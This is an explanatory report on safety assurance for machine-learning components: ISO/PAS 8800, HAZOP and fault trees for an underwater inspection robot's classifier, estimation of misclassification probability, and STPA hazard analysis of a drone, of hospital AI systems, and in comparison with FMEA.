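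Kläs and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector for German roads that may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. Showing this with 99.99% confidence requires fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images. If 0.05% of encounters fall outside the scope, the permitted rate inside it drops to 0.15%, which allows about 105 misses.

Wrong labels also reduce the allowance. Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label could conceal a miss, so they add the share of wrong labels to the measured miss rate. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, the original limit of 149 falls to 64, even with nothing outside the scope. Correcting labels could therefore strengthen this argument more than improving the model would.

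Developers can relax the limits for runtime checks whose performance they can measure. Kläs and colleagues count a GPS check that detects when the car has left Germany. They also recommend out-of-distribution checks like SMIRK's, but would leave them out of the calculation because no data set represents everything outside the scope. Developers therefore can't measure what share of unfamiliar pictures such a check would catch, though they can measure how often it rejects familiar ones.

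The method starts from a target that someone else has set, such as a requirement that the car be safer than a human driver. It was also still a proposal that Kläs and colleagues had yet to apply to real systems.

### Use, criticism and revision

Researchers have begun to apply ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses it with ISO 26262 for a model that estimates a battery's charge, and leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) treats it as filling a gap left by ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies it to an automated-driving feature and recommends it wherever AI adds to the risk of a safety-critical function. None of these papers is a product certification, and none shows that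 the specification reduces accidents.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares standards and rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive on the risks of machine learning, but finds that even together the standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in cars and criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for giving only a few short sections to value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It also argues that when a car maker depends on an outside company for the model, safety engineers must work differently with that supplier. The criticism about value alignment is fair for language models, but it matters less for a stop-sign detector, whose task is much narrower.

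ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned an earlier plan for a two-part version. In October it registered two projects for a full International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology or use. Later parts may add requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, along with examples. Part 2's general requirements are unlikely to state how many stop signs a car may miss, so manufacturers will probably still have to justify that number themselves.

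## An underwater robot: from hazard study to probability of misclassification

The stop-sign example gave no calculation linking the 95% requirement to a tolerable number of missed signs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) sets out a full method for linking the hazards of an inspection robot to the error rate of its image classifier. Engineers derive a limit for the classifier from a tolerable accident rate, then estimate how often the classifier will be wrong in use. The paper links these steps more completely in method than in numbers, because the researchers did not calculate a limit for their own robot.

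The robot is an autonomous underwater vehicle that follows a planned path past pipelines and power cables, inspects them and docks itself in a cage. It ran only in a simulation of a laboratory wave tank containing six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. A YOLOv3 network, an older version of SMIRK's detector, finds and classifies these objects in camera images. For a mission to succeed, the robot must recognise every key asset, hit nothing, keep a minimum distance from each asset and dock safely.

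### HAZOP and its guide words

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP to find hazards in process plants. A team of experts divides the system into nodes, which can be components or the flows between them. The team describes possible deviations from the design at each node by combining an attribute, such as a data value, with a guide word, such as "no", "wrong" or "late". They then ask what could cause each deviation, what it could lead to and what would reduce the risk. One row from the robot's HAZOP concerns the distance to assets.

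| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Data flow from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning |
| Attribute | Data value |
| Guide word | Wrong |
| Cause | Misclassification |
| Consequences | Erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets, a collision or a failed inspection |
| Mitigations | Acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and a larger distance when the robot is uncertain |

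The guide words "too late" and "no value" produce further rows for the same data flow. Adding a mitigation can introduce new safety properties, so the team then repeats the analysis. Acoustic guidance, for example, is another component that can fail.

HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when a system deviates from its intended design. This suits a chemical plant, where engineers know the intended flow and pressure, but it suits a learned classifier less well. The classifier's design seldom defines the right answer for every image, and a team can't look for deviations where no answer is defined.

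The row also stops at "misclassification" without explaining why the classifier would be wrong. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, continues the analysis for the same project, applying HAZOP separately to the whole system, the process of building the model and the inside of the network.

| Level | Node and deviation | Cause | Result | Mitigation |
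|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to classifier: no action | The camera briefly sends no data. | Erratic trajectory | Acoustic guidance |
| Model building | Labelling: wrong label | A person makes a mistake. | Low prediction accuracy | Check the labels. |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction: imprecise | The network has too few layers. | Wrong outputs | Use a deeper network. |

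Some guide words needed new meanings. In a chemical plant "less" can mean too little of an additive, but here it means too little data. Qi and colleagues also added words such as "invalid", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). They call the results at the two lower levels latent hazards, since a wrong label can't damage a pipeline until the robot acts on it.

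The paper connects the levels by looking for matching guide words. For instance, "no localisation" at a lower level might explain "no action" at the system level. The paper acknowledges that this matching fails when experts choose different words for related problems, as they may. It also sketches a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with conditional probabilities, but the numbers are only illustrative.

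The model-building level overlaps with much of Torc's FMEA and adds deliberate attacks. The level inside the network adds less to a safety analysis, because the test score would usually show developers the effect of too few layers. Qi and colleagues did not compare their results with those of a team using ordinary HAZOP, so the value of the extra levels is uncertain.

### From an event chain to a fault tree

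A HAZOP row may list several causes and several consequences, so it is hard to convert directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore pick one cause and one consequence and write out the events between them. In simplified form, the detector misclassifies a pipe, the planner chooses a path too close to it, and the control software follows that path until the robot is no longer at a safe distance.

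A fault tree combines many such chains. The accident is the top event, and the component failures at the bottom are basic events. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, as long as they are small, roughly add at an OR gate.

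The published tree for the robot is partial and has no probabilities. The smaller tree below uses invented ones.

| Event | Place in the tree | Probability per mission |
|---|---|---|
| The robot comes too close to an asset. | Top event: either of the next two | At most 0.001 |
| The thrusters or control software fail. | Basic event | 0.0004 |
| The robot follows an unsafe path. | Both of the next two | At most 0.0006 |
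| The sonar does not catch the error. | Basic event | 0.02 |
| The classifier misidentifies an asset. | Basic event | At most 0.03 |

We can work backwards from the tolerable accident probability of 0.001 to find the classifier's maximum error rate. Thruster and control failures account for 0.0004, which leaves 0.0006 for unsafe paths. The sonar fails to catch one classifier error in 50, so the classifier may be wrong in up to 0.0006 / 0.02 = 0.03 of missions. If the robot meets six assets per mission and any one misclassification can lead to an unsafe path, the classifier's error rate can be at most 0.03 / 6 = 0.005, or one error per 200 assets.

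Engineers can then change the inputs to see which ones matter. Halving the rate of thruster and control failures would raise the classifier's limit only from 0.005 to about 0.0067. But the two sensors might fail together, because a thin cable might give both a faint image and a weak echo. If the sonar missed one in five of the assets that the classifier got wrong, instead of one in 50, the limit would fall to 0.0005. The independence of the two sensors therefore affects the requirement far more than the rate of thruster and control failures.

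The unit in this calculation is an asset, not an image. Dong and colleagues make a similar choice by counting only the first image of each object, so that a hundred images of one pipe do not count as a hundred independent trials. They also count only the errors that affect safety. A full claim about the detector would need limits for how accurately it locates objects, how soon it detects them and how well it tracks them, which they left for later work.

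### Choosing the tolerable accident rate

The first number in the tree can't come from the tree itself. Dong and colleagues list four principles that regulators already use.

| Principle | Where it applies | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | British law, including nuclear energy | Reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonable, given the cost and effort of reducing it further. |
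| Globally at least equivalent (GALE) | French railways | A new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. |
| Substantially equivalent | American medical devices | A new device must be equivalent to one already on the market. |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Not tied to one field | A new system must not significantly raise the risk to the group with the lowest natural death rate. |

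ALARP is a rule for deciding when to stop adding safeguards, and it doesn't set a target accident rate. If a cheap second sonar would halve the risk, ALARP would require it even if the robot already met the limit of 0.001. GALE can provide a target rate, but only if someone has recorded how often the existing systems fail. The mortality principle concerns deaths, so it hardly applies to a robot that scrapes a pipeline with nobody nearby.

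Dong and colleagues prefer to compare the robot with the human divers and remote operators who do such inspections now. Records are scarce, so they urge manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting them. Even a sizeable record may leave the target uncertain. If remote operators came too close to an asset twice in 5,000 inspections, the observed rate would be 1 in 2,500, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 700, a factor of about thirty.

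ISO's standard for these robots, *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (2026), includes fault tree analysis among its methods for predicting failures. It covers sensors and communication devices but excludes the manufacture and operation of batteries and electric motors, so the thruster branch of a fault tree would need evidence from other sources.

### The probability of misclassification

The other half of the method estimates the classifier's actual error rate. Dong and colleagues define the probability of misclassification per random input, λ, as

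λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Op(x) is the operational profile. This is Pai's sum in continuous form. The simplest estimate of λ is the error rate on a test set drawn from real use, but that needs many labelled examples and checks only those exact inputs. A small change to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can change a network's answer. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example.

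The method therefore tests the neighbourhood of each example as well. It divides the possible inputs into m small cells and replaces the integral with a sum:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell's inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose three cells have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and error rates of 0, 1% and 20%. Weighting the error rates by the cell probabilities gives 2.2%, whereas a plain average would give 7%.

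Robustness usually means that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a small region. Robustness alone doesn't show that a classifier is reliable, because one that answers "pipe" to every input is perfectly robust. The answer must also be correct, so each cell needs a true label. The researchers rely on an earlier finding that, in image data sets, images with different true labels lie at least 2r apart. All inputs in a cell smaller than r should therefore have the same true label, so one labelled example is enough to label the whole cell.

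The running example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a unit square into two classes. The points might stand for red and green traffic lights. The estimate takes four steps.

1. **Divide the square.** The researchers estimate r as 0.004013 from the closest pair of points with different labels. They choose cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
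2. **Estimate the profile.** They place a smooth bump on every data point and add up the bumps, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height of the total at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the probability of that cell.
3. **Measure the error in each cell.** They draw random points from the cell, assuming that all positions in it are equally likely, and count the wrong answers. If a cell contains points with different labels, they set its error to 100%.
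4. **Combine the cells.** They multiply each cell's error by its probability and add the results.

Many cells contain no data point, so their labels are unknown. The researchers label each of these cells by a majority vote of the classifier's own answers, assuming the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.

### Why the estimate is below the test error

The researchers repeated the calculation on two more sets of points, one sparse and one dense. The ratios in the last column were calculated for this report.

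| Data set | Test error | Plain average over cells | Estimate of λ | 97.5% upper bound | Test error ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 | 3.7 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 | 9.7 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 | 1.5 |

In the running example, weighting by the profile makes the estimate higher than the plain average because most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, in the middle of the square, where the profile is densest.

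The gap between the estimate and the test error is harder to accept. Dong and colleagues explain that the network is robust, so it makes few errors within the small cells, and the estimate depends mainly on that evidence. But if the test points represent real use, as the method assumes, the test error is itself an unbiased estimate of λ. On a test set of 1,000 points, for example, an error rate of 0.0180 would mean 18 errors. A true rate of 0.0049 would produce about five, and would almost never produce 18 by chance.

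The vote in the empty cells is a more likely explanation. If the classifier is wrong about 90% of an empty cell, the vote adopts the wrong label and the method records an error of 10%. If the classifier is wrong about the whole cell, the method records no error. The three data sets fit this explanation, since the gap is widest for the sparse points, which should leave the most cells empty, and narrowest for the dense ones, but three data sets with different networks can't prove it. Dong and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong where a network fails badly across a whole region, and they suggest paying people to label such regions.

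Smoothing may also lower the estimate. The bumps in the running example have a width setting of 0.2, or fifty cells. If real inputs cluster tightly around the boundary, bumps this wide move some of the probability into easier parts of the square.

### A bound that depends on its assumptions

The upper bound of 0.004899 is only 0.2% above the estimate, and the test error is nearly four times the bound. The researchers calculate the bound as

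upper bound = estimate + 1.96 × √variance.

The reported variance of 0.000004 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.002, which would give a bound of about 0.0088. The published bound follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. The other two data sets show the same pattern, so the column heading is probably wrong.

Even a correctly calculated bound covers only the random error in the estimates of the Opᵢ and λᵢ. The method treats these estimates as independent, although the cells' probabilities must add up to 1 and one choice of bump width affects all of them. If the estimates were independent, those that are too high in some cells would offset those that are too low in others. With 62,500 similar cells, this would shrink the relative error by a factor of about 250, the square root of 62,500. But an error from the wrong bump width, or from the vote in empty cells, can shift many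 estimates in the same direction, and adding more cells does not cancel it.

The difference could change whether this classifier is accepted. Under the hypothetical limit of 0.005, it would pass on the published bound but fail on a bound of 0.0088 or on the test error of 0.0180. Dong and colleagues say that the independence assumption is mainly for mathematical convenience and is hard to justify in practice. They want every assumption to appear in the safety case as a claim that needs its own support.

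### From points to images

Each of the robot's images has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers. Splitting each number's range in two would create 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells, so Dong and colleagues estimate the profile in a compressed feature space. They train a variational autoencoder, a network related to the one that rejected unfamiliar objects in SMIRK, to reduce each image to eight numbers and reconstruct the image from them. Images with similar content should have similar numbers, which makes kernel density estimation feasible.

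The classifier takes images as input, so its error still has to be measured on images. The researchers convert a compressed point back into a clean image, add small random changes to its pixels and measure how often the classifier is wrong. They repeat this for a random selection of points and average the error rates, weighted by the profile. The reconstructions preserve the main features of the objects but blur the background, so the test may miss errors that a cluttered background would cause.

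Errors near an image can be too rare to find by plain random sampling, so the researchers use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. An event with a probability of one in a million can become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At a thousand samples per step, this takes 6,000 samples in total, whereas plain sampling would need millions.

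If the collected images already represent real use, weighting them by the profile counts the frequency of scenes twice, because common scenes already appear more often in the random selection. Suppose 90% of scenes are of a common kind with a 1% error rate and 10% are of a rare kind with a 20% error rate. The true overall rate is 2.9%. If the two kinds take up equal space in the compressed representation, weighting twice gives about 1.2%. A plain average over the selected images would avoid the double counting.

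The researchers first tried the method on two public benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). They trained each network normally and again with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network.

| Benchmark and training | Test error | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
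| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated λ by more than two-thirds. Which network a developer should choose depends on whether images in use contain the kind of pixel changes that the researchers added. A camera may never produce such changes, in which case the 31.5% estimate greatly overstates the risk.

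The estimate also depends heavily on details of the method. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier version, which tested the most probable cells instead of a random selection. That version's estimate for an MNIST network with the same training and test errors was 3.7%, about 77 times the later figure.

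### Results for the robot

Dong and colleagues plotted λ for the underwater robot against the number of sampled images instead of stating a final value. The estimate was lower after adversarial training. Weighting by the profile made little difference because the profile was fairly flat. The researchers did not compare the estimate with a limit from the fault tree, so the study does not show whether either version of the classifier was safe enough.

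Adversarial training also lowered the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.917 to 0.854. The drop was modest for most objects, but for the docking cage it was from 0.911 to 0.715. Safe docking is one of the four properties of a successful mission, so a lower overall λ could hide a higher risk in the last part of the mission. A separate λ for each critical object would avoid this, and the HAZOP row already includes a requirement for minimum reliability on such objects.

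The researchers also tested a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its mean average precision from 0.988 to 0.801 and its score for one-way signs from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues concluded that losing so much ordinary accuracy can make a classifier less reliable even though it is more robust.

In a third study, the researchers applied the method to CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. CORONET uses only 11 inputs, so they could check the estimate against 100,000 plain random samples, and the two agreed. This agreement supports the sampling technique, but it does not show that the random changes to the inputs resemble the differences between real patients. The estimated reliability also fell as the researchers allowed larger changes.

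### Estimating the operational profile

The profile matters because a fault causes harm only when an input triggers it in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. The same applies to adversarial examples. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers waste effort on examples that real use would almost never produce, and proposes searching for likelier ones.

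Dong and colleagues assume that their data set represents real use, but developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of object so that the network learns them all. The researchers suggest correcting for this with records from similar products, simulation or expert judgment, and updating the profile while the system is in service. Images for this purpose don't need labels, so they are much easier to collect than test images.

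A new robot will have few records of any kind. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems that combine several language models, handles small usage logs by estimating a range for each category's share of inputs. In the standard form of this approach, the assessor adds s imaginary inputs to a log of M real ones. If m of the real inputs belong to a category, its share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s).

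Suppose the robot's log has 50 missions, none of them in murky water, and s is 2. The share of murky missions could then be between zero and 3.8%. If the classifier misclassifies 0.3% of assets in clear water and 20% in murky water, its overall error rate is between 0.3% and 1.1%. The invented fault tree's limit of 0.5% falls within that range, so more tests in clear water would not show whether the classifier meets it. The operators would need a longer log or a rule against diving in murky water.

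*CUBICS* (2026) instead estimates reliability separately for each combination of conditions such as rain, wind and time of day. Its synthetic test compares these estimates with the known failure rates used to simulate 5,000 operating cycles.

The reliability of language models depends on the profile in the same way. Zhao reports that in an evaluation in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If those scores carried over to use, someone whose questions were 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second would get right answers 87% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be 59%.

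Zhao, who worked on the robot study, now separates two parts of the profile, how often each task occurs and how the input varies within a task (for example, the different wordings of one question). He warns that a small distance between two inputs does not prove that they represent the same task, and that evaluators must not count variation twice if their test sample already includes it. For the underwater robot, the second part would mean recording how lighting, water clarity and viewing angle change the image of a given pipe, and testing the classifier on those changes instead of uniform pixel noise.

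## STPA: hazard analysis of the control loops around learned models

The underwater robot's HAZOP and fault tree both started from a component doing something wrong, such as a classifier misidentifying a pipe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that a system can also cause an accident when every component works as designed. She developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to anticipate such accidents. An analyst using STPA studies the commands and feedback that pass between a learned model, the machinery and the people around it, whereas a test score covers only the model.

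### Accidents in which no part fails

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines, which the software had to switch off at touchdown. Sensors on the legs detected touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. In the handbook's account, the legs, sensors and software all worked as designed, but the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

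According to Leveson and Thomas, older methods such as FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees rely on decomposition, in which engineers study each part or event separately and then combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if they affect one another only in known, direct ways. Those conditions held well enough for older electromechanical machines, but software allows far more interactions than engineers can foresee by studying the parts.

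The dispute is partly about the word "failure", since the lander did have faulty requirements. An FMEA team that asked what a false touchdown signal would cause could have found the same problem. ISO 21448 also covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, but it concentrates on functions that cannot handle a situation. Leveson argues that functions which are adequate on their own can be dangerous in combination.

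### From losses to loss scenarios

In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts list the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, such as deaths, damage or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which the handbook defines as states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. "The aircraft leaves the runway" is a hazard, but "brake failure" is only a possible cause. The handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the aircraft must stay on the runway".

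In the second step, analysts draw the control structure. A controller is a person, an organisation or a program that gives commands to something else and receives feedback from it. It also has a process model, which is its information about the state of what it controls. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) draws the lander's loop this way. The false touchdown signal is the feedback, "on the ground" is the resulting process model, and switching off the engines is the command.

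Analysts next take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. The handbook's examples for an aircraft's automatic brake show the four possibilities:

- **Not given:** the brake does not engage after landing.
- **Given wrongly:** it engages during a normal takeoff, or brakes too weakly after landing.
- **Mistimed:** it engages too late after touchdown.
- **Wrong duration:** it releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

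Every entry must state the context, because the same braking command is necessary on landing and dangerous on takeoff.

The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. In one accident in the handbook, an aircraft's wheels slid on a wet runway instead of spinning, so the software did not register the landing. It stopped the pilots from using the thrust reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. This step also covers component failures, but they are only one kind of cause.

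### A delivery drone in the wind

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapted STPA to reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated delivery drone. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and a training algorithm makes the actions that earn a higher score, or reward, more likely. The result is a policy, which here is a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into flight commands.

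The drone has to cross open ground, fly through a forest and deliver a parcel within 0.5 m of a target. It may fly at up to 15 m/s. The table shows the whole procedure for one of the drone's three hazards.

| Step | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Losses | Death or injury, damage to property, loss of the drone, a failed mission |
| Hazard | The drone comes too close to an obstacle. |
| Constraint | It must stay at least 0.25 m from every obstacle. |
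| Control loop | The policy receives sensor readings and steers the drone, which changes the next readings. |
| Unsafe control action | The policy steers away too weakly to keep a safe distance. |
| Loss scenario | In a wind of 9 m/s, the corrections are too small or too large, and training had included too little wind. |
| Requirement | Fly only in winds up to 4.5 m/s, or retrain the policy. |

Conventional STPA assumes that analysts can examine control actions separately, but a learned policy is a single network whose workings are hard to separate. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore studied successful flights and divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They trained the policy on the whole mission and tested it on each phase separately. In the avoidance test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and must reach a point the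 same distance beyond it.

This division brings back some of the decomposition that Leveson wanted to avoid. A drone that has just swerved around a tree might begin its descent too fast, and separate tests of the two phases would miss the problem. No phase is devoted to recovering from an excessive manoeuvre, although failing to recover is one of the three hazards.

The researchers list four unsafe actions for an obstacle-avoidance policy: ignoring an obstacle, swerving when there is none, reacting too late and reacting too weakly. They classify the weak reaction as a problem of duration, whereas the handbook classifies weak braking as a command given wrongly. As a result, their list omits the case where a drone starts to avoid a tree and then turns back too soon.

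The researchers tested the policy in increasingly strong winds, with 20 flights at each level. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Wind | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 19–64% |

The drop between 4.5 and 9 m/s is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the last two rows could easily be. With three trees close together and no wind, the policy succeeded in 90% of flights.

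Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds up to 4.5 m/s, but their results contradict this. Even with one tree and no wind, when every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m limit, which breaks the first safety constraint they list. The success rate didn't reflect this because it counted flights that got past the tree, regardless of how close they came. A success rate of 95% in 20 flights would also be weak evidence for safety, because the true failure rate could be as high as 25%.

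To measure closeness, the researchers scored the avoidance flights with a penalty:

penalty = −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25,

where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. At 0.10 m, for example, the penalty is −3. After the tests they added a penalty for closeness to the training reward, along with further training of three million steps at each wind level. They did not publish the results of this retraining, so the study shows how to find the weakness but not whether the remedy works.

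An ordinary test in windy conditions would also have revealed the falling success rate. STPA contributed the separation limit, which exposed a problem in flights that counted as perfect under the success rate. The loop is also narrow, since it leaves out the person who decides to launch the drone and the forecast that person relies on.

### Hazards in hospitals and development teams

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) drew the boundary much more widely in *From Silos to Systems*. They applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

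| System | Model | Who or what acts on the output | A hazard's cause outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | A clinician | The clinician misunderstands the alarm and orders the wrong test. |
| Insulin dosing for diabetes | Reinforcement learning | An automatic pump | The pump does not release enough insulin. |
| Images for video storyboards | Text-to-image model | An artist | Developers set a safety filter badly because a reviewer had too little time before the launch. |

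The researchers kept the four steps and adapted what goes into them. In addition to injury and damage, they included losses of privacy, reputation, creativity and diversity, and they suggest taking such losses from existing lists of harms caused by algorithms. They also drew three control diagrams for each system, covering parts of its development as well as its use. In some diagrams, the controllers are teams, and they control a data set or a model.

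The unsafe control actions fell into three groups: malfunctions, like the pump's; poor design decisions or misuse; and poor communication, such as model developers receiving the wrong safety requirements. A common cause was missing feedback between the people who assembled a data set and the people who later trained a model on it.

One entry for the sepsis alert describes a development error that could raise the test score. The system is supposed to warn clinicians before they suspect an infection, but the data team might choose input variables that already reflect a clinician's suspicion. A model with these variables could look very accurate on past records because the inputs contain part of the answer. In use, it would give little or no early warning.

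The clinician's response matters as much as the model's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model detects 90% of infections in time and clinicians respond correctly to 70% of those alarms. Then only 63% of infected babies benefit. Raising the model's detection rate to 99% would increase this to 69%, compared with 81% if clinicians instead responded correctly to 90% of the alarms. If a hospital requires its doctors to act on the alert, the direction of control changes, because the software in effect controls the doctor. A false alarm then affects the patient more directly.

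Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that command and feedback arrows represent shared decisions and social influence poorly. The analysts' values also affect the results, and the work takes time and expertise. The study relied on interviews, meetings and published descriptions, and four graduate students tried out the guideline. The researchers did not compare PHASE with another method or check its hazards against later incidents. The cases therefore show that analysts can apply STPA to quite different models, but not how many of the important hazards they find.

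### Comparisons with FMEA

Leveson and Thomas write in the handbook that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, and took much less time and money. Independent comparisons are less favourable to STPA.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on a car's collision-avoidance system. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA 22. Eight of the FMEA hazards did not appear in the STPA results, which contradicts the handbook's claim. STPA found 11 hazards that FMEA missed, according to the table that matches the two lists, but a diagram in the same paper gives nine. The counts differ because two of the broader STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards.

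The two methods also found similar proportions of software errors, even though STPA's supporters regard software as one of its strengths. But STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for delayed or missing messages between components. Neither method found any hazards caused by human error, perhaps because the system needs little human input.

This analysis was arguably not a good example of STPA, because many of the listed hazards name a failed component, such as the object-detection system, and the later handbook tells analysts to avoid this. The STPA results came from an earlier study by Sulaman and colleagues. Each method was used in only one analysis, so differences in the results could come from the analysts' skill rather than the method.

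In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) dealt with part of this problem. They divided 21 students into three groups and gave them three systems to analyse, for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. Each group used all three methods, a different one for each system.

| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
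|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The paper calls the first measure recall, but the three shares add up to exactly 100%. That could happen only if no two methods produced the same requirement, or if the researchers counted repeated requirements separately. The second explanation is more likely, so the figures probably show each method's share of the requirements produced, not the share of real requirements it found.

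STPA also took longer, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. When results are measured per minute, its lead over FMEA falls from 36% to about 10%. The students had little experience with safety analysis, and the STPA groups used nearly all of the two hours available. Experienced engineers with more time might get different results from any of the methods.

### Whether analysts agree

A hazard analysis can miss real hazards and report false ones. Measuring either error requires a reference list of hazards, which researchers usually ask experts to write. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) used such a list to evaluate STPA and two related methods. STPA identified the most risks, but its validity and reliability were only weak to moderate. The researchers measured reliability by having the same analysts repeat their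 work. The differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

If analysts do not closely reproduce their own results, two separate teams are unlikely to agree any better, though Hulme and colleagues did not test this directly. Liu and colleagues noted a similar problem with FMEA.

McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, reported a better result for STPA, which had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate of four methods when compared with a benchmark analysis. But a different analyst applied each method, so STPA's result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

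Combining several analyses may help. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a study of one of the related methods, individual participants performed poorly, but pooling their results significantly improved validity. If each analyst finds 40% of the hazards and their misses are independent, three analysts together find about 78% (1 − 0.6³). Analysts with the same training will probably overlook some of the same hazards, which reduces the benefit. Pooling also combines everyone's false hazards.

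### Why developers seldom do it, and what language models add

Outside traditional safety-critical industries, few developers of learned systems carry out a hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) summarises interview studies of why. Developers lack expertise, incentives, resources and support from managers, and the paperwork does not fit rapid, exploratory work. Successful analysis is also hard to reward because the result is that no accident happens.

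A trial at Google suggests that STPA can be worth the effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes how two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for threats to a service's reliability. Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgment was made in hindsight, but the analysis cost little compared with a major outage.

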